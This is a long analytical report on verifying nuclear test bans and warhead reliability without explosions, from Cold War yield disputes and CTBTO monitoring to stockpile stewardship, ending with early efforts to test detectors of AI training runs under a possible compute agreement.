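The estimates also had random error. Officials described them as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine object that this is very unlikely, because a 300-kiloton test would be measured at 150 or less fewer than one time in 40. It would be just as likely to be measured at more than 600. If a state tested twice at 300 kilotons and the errors were independent, the chance of both tests being measured at or below the legal limit of 150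 would be less than 1 in 1,600.

Combining several kinds of measurement reduces the random error further. If each of *Z* independent methods is accurate to within a factor *K*, together they are accurate to within

*F* = *K*^(1/√*Z*).

Combining two methods that are each accurate to a factor of two narrows the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.6, and combining three narrows it to 1.5. Combining methods does not remove a bias that distorts every test at a site in the same direction. To correct for that bias, analysts needed the true yields of some Soviet explosions. They had such figures for Nevada because the United States had declassified enough yields to calibrate its own site (Evernden and Marsh, 1987).

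The treaty's negotiators had foreseen this, and the original protocol required the two sides to exchange data, including yields, on two tests from each geologically distinct testing area once they had ratified the treaty. Several senators held up ratification partly because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests well enough. This delayed the exchange of data that might have settled their doubts. The exchange took place in June 1988.

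Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials exaggerated the uncertainty because they wanted to continue testing. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that supported a test ban, so this account of the officials' motives comes from one side of the dispute. The claim that the Soviet Union complied has broader support. Even after correction with the best estimate of the bias, a few Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit. But van der Vink and Paine, citing OTA's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a study by the research office of the US Congress, conclude that all of them were within the scatter expected from legal tests. If a country tests right at a limit, half of all unbiased estimates will be above it. Estimates from surface waves, which are less affected by hot rock in the mantle, put the seven largest Soviet explosions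 from 1976 to 1982 at nearly identical yields, close to 150 kilotons, which suggests that the Soviet Union did test close to the limit.

### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

The Reagan administration was dissatisfied with seismic estimates and wanted to measure yields at the test site. Its preferred method, CORRTEX, required lowering an electrical cable into a second hole about ten metres from the one that held the nuclear device. When the device exploded, the shock wave crushed the cable, starting at the end nearest the explosion, and instruments at the surface recorded how fast the cable shortened. Analysts then calculated the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock.

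Van der Vink and Paine dispute supporters' description of the method as a direct measurement. They argue that it is as indirect as seismology, since both infer the yield from the movement of the surrounding rock. The formula for converting speed to yield also came from American nuclear tests. For a test near 150 kilotons, an error of only one metre in the distance between device and cable would change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

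Yield estimates also depended on which part of the recording analysts used. Piledriver, an American test in granite, had an announced yield of 62 kilotons. Estimates from a 4.5-millisecond stretch of the recording ranged from 45 to 175 kilotons and averaged 110. Estimates from a narrower stretch averaged 60, but analysts needed earlier tests in similar rock to know which stretch to use. The administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites for explosions larger than 50 kilotons in types of rock where the United States had already tested.

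The two governments agreed to try the method on one explosion each. On 17 August 1988, the United States set off a nuclear device called Kearsarge in Nevada while Soviet scientists took measurements. On 14 September, an American team took measurements at a Soviet test near Semipalatinsk. Each side could compare its own method with the host's at a site it had previously studied only from a distance.

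The Washington Post reported that the CORRTEX cables had measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while the State Department insisted that the test had complied. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. If 140 was correct, the cables read 11 to 16 per cent too high, well within the margin of error the Americans had claimed for them. Allowing the same margin would have cleared many of the Soviet tests that Washington had called likely violations.

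The experiment showed that rival nuclear powers could admit each other's scientists and instruments to highly secret test sites. New verification protocols followed, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990. Earlier that year, the US government had stopped calling Soviet violations "likely" and said only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit.

Outside scientists could not use the experiment to tell which method was better, because the United States refused to release the yield of the Soviet test or of five earlier ones that Moscow had disclosed. According to one sworn account, Soviet officials had been willing to publish the figures. Researchers had to rely on a 1989 Soviet journal article that listed the yields of many past explosions. They also had Lg-wave measurements from a Norwegian array for four of these explosions, and the resulting yield estimates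 were all within a factor of 1.3 of the announced yields. This matches the accuracy the Americans claimed for CORRTEX, though four explosions are a small sample.

The White House had also turned down a chance to collect better seismic data. In 1986 NRDC arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three temporary seismic stations around the Semipalatinsk site. The following year, members of Congress proposed 12 official stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the proposal while criticising seismologists for having no hard data from there. A government can prolong a verification dispute by declining to collect the data that would settle it.

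The joint experiment tested how well each side could measure an announced explosion at a known place. CORRTEX cannot detect secret tests, because someone has to drill the hole and install the cable beforehand. The experiment was possible only because the 1974 treaty still allowed tests of up to 150 kilotons. Under a complete ban, neither country could have provided the explosion, and an equivalent experiment for AI could face the same problem.

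### North Korea's six tests

North Korea has carried out the only declared nuclear tests since the IMS began operating. These six tests served as unintended trials of the network, which recorded all of them (CTBTO, 2026).

| Date | Body-wave magnitude | Radionuclide evidence from the IMS |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | Xenon-133 in Canada about two weeks later |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | None |
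| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | Two xenon isotopes in Japan after 55 days |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | None conclusive |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | None conclusive |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | None conclusive |

The first test is the most informative about the network's sensitivity. Its yield was probably below a kiloton, and the IMS was little more than half built, yet 22 of its seismic stations detected the explosion. By 2013 the network was much larger, and 94 seismic stations recorded a stronger test.

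Seismic detection was also fast. In 2013 governments received the first automatic location of North Korea's nuclear test little more than an hour after the explosion, before North Korea announced it. Software at the data centre in Vienna produces these first results as a list of events, which analysts check and correct over the following days.

At these magnitudes, seismologists can identify an explosion from the pattern of forces at its source. They calculate which combination of forces would reproduce the recorded waves, then divide it into components. *Seismic detection of strong ground motions by MW5.6 North Korean nuclear explosion* reports that an equal push in all directions, typical of explosions, made up 62 per cent of the source in the September 2016 test and 53 per cent in the 2017 test. The component that matches slip on a fault made up 6 and 20 per cent respectively, and the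 rest was a mixed component. Even these large tests therefore differed considerably from an ideal explosion. The 2017 test was about nine times as strong as the 2016 test by seismic moment.

The network's radionuclide results were much poorer, with convincing evidence of radioactive gas from only two of the six tests. With so few cases, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 78 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). Well-sealed rock can hold the gas underground until most of it has decayed, and any gas that escapes may blow away from the stations. More stations would improve the chance of detecting escaped gas, but would not help when the rock holds it in.

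The 2013 detection showed that a small amount of gas can help analysts date a nuclear explosion weeks later. The station at Takasaki in Japan measured xenon-133 and the longer-lived xenon-131m. Once xenon has separated from the other fission products, the ratio of xenon-131m to xenon-133 doubles about every nine days, so analysts can use it to estimate how much time has passed. The ratio indicated a nuclear explosion more than 50 days earlier, which fitted the February test. A Russian station also detected xenon.

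The isotopes were less useful for estimating the yield. *Delayed signatures of underground nuclear explosions* compares the Russian measurements with simulations of gas leaking from a North Korean test. Only yields of 5 to 8 kilotons reproduced both measured ratios, but the margins of error covered the whole simulated range of 1 to 10 kilotons.

Seismic evidence was enough to persuade governments that the other four explosions were nuclear tests because North Korea announced them and the signals came from its known test site. If North Korea had denied testing, analysts would have had clear evidence of large explosions but no physical proof from the IMS that they were nuclear.

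### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a US undersecretary of state, said in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. It was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory of the test ban. The alleged explosion would have been far smaller than any of North Korea's tests.

On the same day, the CTBTO replied that the IMS had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. This is compatible with its statement eleven days later about two very small events. The reply is weak evidence that China did not test, because the network would probably have found nothing "consistent with" a nuclear test even if China had set off an explosion well below 500 tonnes.

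The CTBTO's published coordinates for the two events are nearly 60 km apart. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, places both more than 100 km from the test site. *Science* notes that two events so close in time can come from an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity, or from two small earthquakes. A collapse would happen where the explosion did, so the published coordinates do not fit the first explanation. But they may be badly wrong for such weak events. NORSAR, which found a signal from the Lop Nur region at the same time, warned that the signal's position "cannot be tightly constrained".

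NORSAR also found that the P-waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as they tend to be for explosions. Natural earthquakes can show the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded the event. Ben Dando of NORSAR told NPR, in a report carried by Connecticut Public (2026), that the event could still have been natural and that he could neither confirm nor deny a test.

Even if the event was an explosion, it may not have been nuclear. Christopher Wright, an independent analyst quoted by Science, thinks a chemical explosion of a few tons could have produced the same signal.

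Kitov used correlation detectors to look for events the network's routine processing had missed. He took 76 past events from the region as templates and searched the IMS data for 21 to 23 June 2020. The routine bulletin listed only one event in the area, of magnitude 3.87, which he considered too strong to be mistaken for the alleged test. The automatic search produced 30, 12 of them on 22 June.

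Most of the 30 were in places with known seismic or industrial activity, and 20 occurred between 06:00 and 15:00 Universal Time. Kitov takes this as a sign of mining and other industry. No analyst had yet reviewed the list, and he did not identify any entry as a nuclear test. The more sensitive detector had found many more events, but it did not make any of them easier to identify. The templates came from bulletins that begin in 2003, seven years after China's last acknowledged test, so none was a recording of a known Chinese nuclear explosion.

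Other evidence has not settled the matter. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no significant change around the northern tunnels between late March and 25 June 2020, but the test site is large and an underground explosion may leave no visible traces. American officials have not said whether they have other intelligence, such as samples of radioactive gas. Paul Richards, now at Columbia University, suggests that China's earthquake network probably holds recordings that would help, but most of these are closed to foreigners.

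### Testing a worldwide network with real earthquakes

In a staged exercise, the organisers know the right answer and the participants do not, so the organisers can mark the participants' results. The earliest international trials of test-ban monitoring only partly met this standard. The Group of Scientific Experts, which advised the disarmament negotiators in Geneva, ran three technical tests before the CTBT existed. Participating countries recorded whatever earthquakes and explosions occurred, since the group did not plant any events, then tried to build a common list from their data.

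In the first test, in 1984, national centres measured the arrival times and strengths of signals and exchanged these figures over the weather services' telegraph network. In the second, in 1991, they also exchanged recordings, and experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington each worked on the results. Both tests required much manual work in many countries, and analysts did not all pick out signals in the same way. For the third test, which began in January 1995, the group therefore had the main stations send continuous data directly to a single centre near Washington. The IMS uses the same design.

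These tests revealed faults in communication and data processing. They were less useful for measuring accuracy because nobody knew the true location or cause of most events. The third test had some better evidence because China and France carried out ten nuclear tests between May 1995 and July 1996. The prototype network could therefore be tried on real nuclear explosions shortly before the ban.

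### Inspections with planted evidence

On-site inspection depends on exercises more than any other part of the verification system, because no real inspection can take place until the treaty enters into force. The CTBTO (2025) lists full-scale rehearsals in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, before the latest one. In each of these two, one fictional country accused another of a secret nuclear test, and stand-in inspectors had to establish the facts within the treaty's time and access limits.

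The 2008 exercise took place at the old Semipalatinsk test site, where the ground still carried traces of real explosions. It exposed gaps in equipment and procedures, and the CTBTO spent the following years closing them and rehearsing parts of an inspection separately. The 2014 exercise, beside the Dead Sea, lasted five weeks and used 15 of the 17 permitted search techniques. Federica Petrucci and other young researchers later compared the two exercises. Their recommendations, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper*, include better logistics and data integration. Tests of individual instruments would not reveal weaknesses in these areas, because a team with excellent sensors may still fail if equipment arrives late or if nobody combines the gas samples with the seismic readings in time to choose where to search next.

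The third exercise was scheduled for 10 October to 20 November 2026 in Namibia's Erongo region. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that about 250 people took part and that 150 tonnes of equipment went there by sea and air. Treaty members nominated the stand-in inspectors, and external evaluators judged their work. Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) reports that the inspectors had to search about 900 square kilometres, close to the treaty's maximum of 1,000, for sites the organisers had planted. The CTBTO planned to try out equipment including sensors for changes in gravity and electrical resistance, which can reveal a hidden cavity.

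Whether such an exercise is a fair test depends on who writes the scenario. If the inspectors' own managers chose the planted evidence, they might favour clues their instruments detect well. Planning documents in CTBTO's *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)* mention an external Scenario Task Force for the Namibia exercise. Separating the scenario writers from the inspectors helps keep the answer secret and makes an easy scenario less likely.

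The evidence in a staged inspection exercise is simulated. The organisers cannot set off a nuclear explosion under the search area, so they have to decide from theory and past tests what traces one would leave. For example, the same uncertain models of how gas seeps through fractured rock may guide both the scenario and the inspectors' sampling plan. If the models are wrong, the team can do everything right in the exercise and still look in the wrong place after a real test. One exercise every six to twelve years is far too few to estimate how often inspectors would miss a violation. The exercises are better suited to finding out what goes wrong when a large team has to do the whole job under pressure.

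### Blind samples for radionuclide laboratories

The treaty names 16 laboratories that can re-examine samples from IMS radionuclide stations. The CTBTO has tested them roughly every year since 2000. It sends them samples whose contents only the organisers know, and each laboratory must identify the radioactive substances and measure the amount of each. In one round the organisers distributed a simulated measurement of fission products instead of a physical sample, so every laboratory analysed the same data.

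A good laboratory must also judge its own uncertainty correctly. Organisers of such tests often use the score

*ζ* = (*x* − *x*₀) / √(*u*² + *u*₀²),

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *x*₀ the reference value, and *u* and *u*₀ their stated uncertainties. A score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and one beyond 3 normally counts as a failure. Suppose the reference is 10.0 ± 0.2 and a laboratory reports 10.9 ± 0.3. Its score is 2.5, even though its answer is only 9 per cent too high, because it claimed more precision than it had. With an uncertainty of 0.6 it would have scored 1.4. The American panel that chose too small a correction for Soviet tests would have done badly by this standard.

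Blind samples can expose mistakes that a laboratory would never notice by repeating its own measurements. For instance, some radioactive atoms emit two gamma rays almost at once. If both strike the detector, it registers them as one ray of higher energy, and a laboratory that does not correct for this will underestimate the amount of the substance every time.

Blind tests of laboratories are the most realistic blind tests in the verification system, because scientists can legally make the radioactive substances that a nuclear explosion produces, in harmless amounts and without an explosion. The organisers can include both contaminated and clean samples, repeat the test every year and count misses as well as false alarms. However, the tests cover only the last step, laboratory analysis, and do not show whether xenon from an explosion would reach a monitoring station.

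## Stockpile stewardship as validation without testing

Stockpile stewardship is the American programme for keeping nuclear weapons reliable without exploding any. Its engineers want to know whether a warhead would work, while test-ban analysts want to know whether their monitoring network would detect a detonation. Both have to justify their conclusions without being allowed to set off a nuclear explosion, and the weapons engineers have worked on this problem for over thirty years with large budgets. The government requested $4.2 billion for the programme's research and engineering account in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025).

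### What replaced the tests

When American testing stopped in 1992, specialists disagreed about what should follow. Some thought that laboratory science could never replace explosions and that testing would have to resume. Others thought neither testing nor laboratory science was necessary, because factories could rebuild each weapon exactly as before. Exact rebuilding proved impossible, partly because environmental rules no longer allowed some of the old processes. Eventually the view prevailed that engineers could maintain confidence in the weapons by understanding them better. *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005) recounts this history. It was written by members of JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government.

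The programme begins with surveillance. Engineers take weapons out of the stockpile, dismantle them and look for cracks, corrosion and other signs of ageing. They can test many of the non-nuclear parts, such as firing circuits, at full scale and in large enough numbers to calculate a failure rate. But the only complete test of the nuclear explosive package is a nuclear explosion.

A warhead's plutonium core, or pit, is a particular concern because radioactive decay slowly damages the metal. Scientists compare new plutonium with old and artificially aged samples. Tests before 2010 showed no deterioration that mattered to a weapon's performance, partly because some of the damage repairs itself. Some effects of ageing have appeared since then.

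In subcritical experiments, researchers use chemical explosives to study how plutonium behaves under high pressure. No self-sustaining chain reaction takes place, so neither the CTBT nor the American moratorium forbids them. The United States had carried out 34 by May 2024 and plans to reach three a year by the end of the decade.

Laser fusion lets physicists study, on a tiny scale, some of the extreme conditions inside a nuclear explosion. At the National Ignition Facility in California, powerful lasers compress a capsule of hydrogen fuel until its nuclei fuse. Eardley and colleagues expected the facility to spend the years to 2010 trying to reach ignition, the point at which fusion releases more energy than the lasers deliver. It first did so in December 2022. Physicists had no records of successful shots to correct their models, so the delay is better evidence about predicting how untried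 designs will perform than about predicting the performance of weapons that had already worked.

Simulation codes combine the results of this work to calculate how a weapon would behave if, for instance, its plutonium were forty years old. Researchers check the codes against new experiments and records of past nuclear tests. The United States conducted 1,054 nuclear tests by its own count, but Eardley and colleagues note that instruments mostly recorded overall results such as yield, and that few tests examined any one function of any one type of weapon.

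### How engineers measure confidence

The laboratories had too few relevant tests to calculate reliability as a success rate. In the early 2000s they began to use quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), which estimates how far each critical step in the explosion is from failing.

Eardley and colleagues use the example of a petrol engine. Any spark above a certain strength ignites the fuel in a cylinder and releases about the same energy, while a weaker spark fails to ignite it. They call this step a "gate" because all that matters is whether the engine gets through it, and they call the sudden drop in output near the threshold a "cliff". Ordinary error analysis assumes that a small change in input produces a proportionately small change in output. That works well far from the cliff but fails close to it, so engineers need to know how far away they are.

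The National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology*, part of a review that Congress requested, defines the margin as

*M* = *V* − *T*,

where *V* is the best estimate of what the weapon delivers at that step, at the low end of its normal range, and *T* is the best estimate of the minimum needed. Both estimates can be wrong. If *U*₁ is how far the true value might fall below *V*, and *U*₂ how far the true threshold might lie above *T*, the total uncertainty is

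*U* = *U*₁ + *U*₂.

When *M*/*U* is greater than 1, the step should succeed even if both estimates are wrong by the full amount allowed. Engineers want a ratio well above 1 because *U* is itself an estimate.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a part delivers 100 units of energy and the next step needs 60. The output could be 12 units lower than estimated and the threshold 8 units higher, so *U* is 20. After some decades, ageing has reduced the output to 88. In the last row, the engineers have overlooked a process that could reduce it by a further 15.

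| Case | *V* | *T* | *M* | *U* | *M*/*U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New part | 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Aged part | 88 | 60 | 28 | 20 | 1.4 |
| Aged part, with the overlooked process included | 88 | 60 | 28 | 35 | 0.8 |

Surveillance would reveal the change from the first row to the second, and engineers could replace the part before the ratio fell too far. They would not see the change from the second row to the third, because the part is the same in both. The official ratio would remain 1.4 as long as nobody knew about the missing process.

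The ratio also means little unless engineers agree on what *U* stands for. At the time of the Research Council's review, the laboratories had no common rule on whether *U* meant one standard deviation or two. If errors follow a normal distribution, a ratio of 2 implies a 2.3 per cent chance of failure under the first reading and about 0.003 per cent under the second. Real errors may not be normally distributed. At a ratio of 3, a normal distribution gives about one failure in 740 if *U* is one standard deviation. The Lorentzian distribution, which has a similar peak but much longer tails, gives about one in 10 if *U* is half the width of the peak at half its height.

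A single failure percentage can also describe two different risks. The National Research Council imagines one stockpile in which 10 per cent of weapons fail because of loose manufacturing, and another in which the weapons are practically identical and there is a 10 per cent chance that none works, because scientists may have misjudged a property of the material. Using two weapons raises the chance of at least one success to 99 per cent in the first stockpile, but in the second it stays at 90 per cent however many are used. Seismologists face the same difficulty when neighbouring stations share an error that averaging cannot remove.

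### What outside reviewers concluded

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have examined the stewardship programme several times. When the National Academy of Sciences published *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), the programme was still in its early stages and its success was uncertain. Ten years later, the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) concluded that the country was better placed than ever to maintain its weapons without testing. The panel had concerns about the future, but it did not attribute them to "intrinsic technical limitations", according to a summary by the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group. It was more concerned about whether the government would keep paying for the work and retain skilled people.

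Eardley and colleagues examined how the laboratories applied the new method to particular weapons. For most of the possible failures the laboratories studied, *M*/*U* was between 2 and 10. These ratios may not be directly comparable with the Research Council's, because Eardley and colleagues define the margin more strictly and subtract the uncertainty from it first. At least one component had an unsatisfactory ratio. The laboratory responded with a design change that would raise the ratio considerably, with a small reduction elsewhere in the weapon. The laboratory therefore used the method to find and repair a weakness without a nuclear test, though no test has confirmed that the repair was necessary or that it worked.

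The newest review is JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), which Congress also requested. It finds that the stockpile's plutonium is ageing slowly and that the changes so far do not cast doubt on how the weapons would perform today, but it is more cautious about the future. A new underground facility for subcritical experiments is behind schedule, and JASON wants experiments to start there before 2030 if possible and no later than 2035. The laboratories expect to deliver updated estimates of margins and uncertainties for each weapon by 2030.

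All these reviewers had to judge the evidence and reasoning because there was no new explosion to compare with a prediction. Three decades of favourable assessments therefore show that well-informed people, including some from outside the laboratories, kept finding the case convincing, but not that the predictions were correct.

### Tuned codes and hidden errors

Critics of the method have good reason to worry about the codes. Physicists do not fully understand some of the processes in a nuclear explosion, so the codes represent them with four adjustable numbers, called "knobs". Users set the knobs so that the simulation matches past tests. According to the National Research Council, the knobs represent the largest gap in scientists' understanding of how a nuclear weapon explodes.

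A code that matches old tests after such tuning may still model the physics incorrectly. Two errors can cancel each other in the tested designs and stop cancelling when something changes. The Research Council also found that the laboratories did not separately measure the errors caused by dividing space and time into steps that are too coarse. Users could mistake such an error for faulty physics and adjust a parameter to compensate, which would make the simulation match the test while leaving the error in place.

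The danger grows as a weapon's design departs from those in the archive, and nobody has a good way to measure the difference. Researchers can calculate a code's error for a past test, but for an untested case they must judge whether it is similar enough for the error to be about the same. The Research Council concluded that this judgment depends heavily on expert opinion. Seismologists have the same problem when they apply the Nevada results elsewhere.

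Errors in *U* are even harder to find. The laboratories usually estimate *U* by varying a code's inputs and seeing how much the results change. If the code leaves out an important process, varying its inputs will never reveal the omission. The Research Council calls this method circular, because the laboratories use the codes to decide which parts of the same codes need improvement. It adds that the method often assumes an imperfect code is good at calculating its own sensitivity to errors.

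Experts may also be overconfident. Eardley and colleagues recall that NASA once put the chance of a fatal Space Shuttle crash at one in 100,000, when the actual rate was between one and two in 100. They suggest checking weapons designers' confidence by counting the past tests that surprised the designers, either because the yield differed from the prediction or because there was an unexpected nuclear yield. From informal conversations, they put the number at about 24, or about 2 per cent of all American tests. They considered this rate acceptable because it is lower than the chance that the weapons' delivery or control systems will fail.

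This figure is rough because nobody had gone through the records to count. It may be too high for today's weapons, because designers tested and analysed them more carefully than earlier ones and because some of the surprising tests were deliberate attempts to explore the unknown. But it may understate how often today's designers would be surprised, because they have never had their mistakes corrected by nuclear tests, as their predecessors regularly did.

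### How defenders of the method reply

Defenders mainly answer that a large margin protects a weapon even from errors in the codes that nobody has thought of. In the invented example, a part that delivered 130 units when new and 118 after ageing would have a margin of 58, and the overlooked process would still leave *M*/*U* at about 1.7. Engineers can therefore respond to doubts about *U* by increasing *M*. But a change that increases the margin also makes the weapon less like the one that was tested, which may increase the uncertainty.

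Weapons scientists can also test the codes on data that nobody used to tune them. They can predict the result of a subcritical experiment before running it, much as the teams in Nevada predict the signals from a chemical explosion before setting it off. These experiments check separate parts of the physics, but they cannot show that the codes combine those parts correctly for a full nuclear explosion.

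Eardley and colleagues reply to the objection that there may be "unknown unknowns" by arguing that it proves too much, since it would rule out anything short of renewed testing. They also thought that designers already understood nearly everything about the weapons, at least qualitatively. This second argument is weaker than it sounds, because those same designers would have to notice any gap in their own understanding. Eardley and colleagues concede elsewhere that the method cannot exclude a failure mode that everyone has missed.

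Their better argument is that renewed testing would not solve the problem either. Even if the United States resumed underground tests, it could never carry out enough of them to calculate failure rates for each function of each weapon. A successful test would show only that one warhead worked on that day. Engineers would still need models to assess the rest of the stockpile, or warheads of the same design ten years later.

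The programme has also taught scientists things that testing did not. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that participants at a workshop of government officials, JASON members and independent experts widely agreed that the laboratories know significantly more about the weapons than they did in the testing era. When designers could test a weapon to find out whether it worked, they had less need to understand exactly why.

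### The debate over resuming tests

These arguments became politically urgent on 29 October 2025, when President Trump wrote on social media that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. The post followed Russian announcements of tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, according to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026). Those tests were of delivery systems, not nuclear explosives, so it was unclear what an equal response would be.

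American law might not prevent the United States from resuming nuclear tests. A 1992 act prohibited underground tests after September 1996 unless a foreign state carried one out, and several have done so since. The practical obstacles are larger. The government aims to be able to carry out a simple test, with few instruments, within 36 months of a president's decision. Complying with environmental and safety rules accounts for much of that time, though a president could declare an emergency and waive them.

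Supporters of nuclear testing give several reasons. Arms Control Today's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee* reports that Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued in 2024 that the United States must test new weapons in the real world and not rely only on computer models. Others have said that a test would strengthen Washington's hand in arms control talks with Russia and China. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, wants tests to find out how well modern technology would withstand a nuclear explosion (Bolt 2026, *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear Weapons Again*). Only O'Brien's argument challenges stewardship directly, and it concerns new weapons.

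The officials responsible for the existing warheads have not asked for tests. Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, told senators in March 2026 that he supported the latest certification of the stockpile (Navy Times, *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*, 2026). In May, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said there was no need to resume explosive testing (Salem, *Wright*, 2026). But he added that a president might want a test for "other reasons", according to the Russian news agency TASS.

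Opponents of renewed testing argue that the United States would lose more than it gained. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, points out that the United States has carried out far more tests than Russia or China and has much better computers. If all three resumed testing, the other two would have more to learn. *Experts* (Losey 2025) reports the same view from other specialists. President Putin said in October 2025 that Russia would respond in kind to anyone else's tests.

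Members of Congress from Nevada have tried to restrict the president's ability to order a nuclear test. In *Member Day Testimony Before the House Armed Services Committee*, Titus (2026) asked for the annual defence bill to ban explosive testing. Horsford's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed in June, would require Congress to approve any test, and would allow one only if another country had tested or there was a technical need.

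By late November 2026 the United States had still not carried out a nuclear test or ruled one out. In March the State Department was working out how to carry out Trump's order. By October, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026), the administration was also pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. That month, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association argued for voluntary measures at former test sites to let governments show one another they were not carrying out very small explosions. Site visits might settle suspicions that neither stewardship nor the monitoring network can.

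### What the confidence depends on

Confidence in the untested stockpile is highest for the weapons that have changed least. Engineers need to show only that a design that once worked still does, not that their codes can predict any nuclear explosion. The National Research Council concluded that a new warhead could in principle be certified without a test if it were close enough to tested designs, but it told the laboratories to find ways of measuring that closeness. Even weapons built to old designs change as their materials age and factories replace parts using different processes.

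The archive of past tests matters just as much. Without it, engineers would have no data for calibrating the adjustable parameters in their codes and no record of how often test results surprised designers. Hecker's argument against renewed testing assumes that a large archive is a real advantage and that countries with fewer tests cannot easily reproduce it with computers. China, for example, has far fewer tests to check its codes against.

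Validation without testing also requires the physics to stay the same. Plutonium decays at a known rate, and the same physical laws govern a weapon that worked in 1990 and one in the stockpile today, so old records remain relevant even though the instruments that made them are obsolete. Weapons age slowly enough for scientists to measure the effects and replace parts before a performance margin disappears.

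Finally, the work needs continuing review by people who did not do it. Federal law requires the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of nuclear forces to assess the stockpile every year, and Congress has repeatedly brought in outside scientists to review it. These reviewers are not fully independent, because they rely on the same secret archive and often on the laboratories' own codes. In its 2026 review, JASON warned that statistical analysis of historical data is risky when the original tests were not designed to answer the question, and it called for rigorous external review before anyone bases a major decision on the results.

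## How detectors of AI training runs are being tested

No treaty limits AI training, so researchers can still test a detector by carrying out the training that a ban would prohibit. Nuclear specialists lost the equivalent option in 1996. In 2026 several groups recorded chips while they trained models and while they did other work, then counted how often a detector misclassified the activity. The tests produced real error rates, but only for very small systems. None of the groups' published results from real hardware involves more than eight chips working together.

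### What inspectors could observe

Researchers are working on five main approaches.

| Approach | What inspectors observe | What it can help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Finding undeclared data centres | Electricity use, satellite and aerial images, communications | No large group of chips lies outside the agreement |
| Workload classification | A chip's power draw or its own sensor readings | The chip is or is not training a model |
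| Bandwidth limits | How much data passes between groups of chips | The groups cannot train a large model together in a practical time |
| Traffic recording | Digital fingerprints of everything that enters or leaves a cluster | The operator's later account of that traffic is true |
| Recomputation | The results of re-running a sample of declared work | The chips did the work that the operator declared |

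These approaches depend on one another. Re-running declared work can't detect work the operator didn't declare, so inspectors also need a record of the cluster's traffic or a limit on it. The last four are no help at a site inspectors don't know about.

Even such a site that is large enough to matter may be hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, estimates that a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts. An electricity company would notice that load but could not identify an AI data centre from it alone, because other kinds of facility use as much. Intercepted communications give only a weak signal, because the distinctive traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Yet a site of that size could take little more than a day to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

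MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres. Many data centres don't train AI, while the supply chain for advanced chips has a few bottlenecks that governments could watch.

### "Only inference" or "training within limits"

Inspectors at a known data centre could try to establish either that the chips run only inference or that any training stays within agreed limits. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, calls the first "inference-only verification" and the second "training verification". Verifying a limit also requires measuring how much computation the training used, just as verifying compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty required measuring the size of nuclear explosions.

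Inference-only checks are attracting more interest, partly because they look achievable sooner. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, discusses wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, which would erase a newly trained model before anyone could copy it to the machines that serve users. It also covers recomputation strict enough to leave almost no room for hidden data in a cluster's output. According to the essay, any one of several such measures would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. It also offers a guess that developers would need at least a year to get around them, unless AI greatly sped up the research.

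Lui's article, published on 1 December 2026, warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification. Lui accepts that it could support a coordinated global pause in training, but an agreement that can verify only inference has to stop all training. Training verification is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue.

The draft agreement permits some training below its ceiling. At a site that does such training, a monitor that only distinguishes training from inference could not show whether the site was breaking the rules. Governments could confine permitted training to a few separate sites, but inspectors there would still have to measure it.

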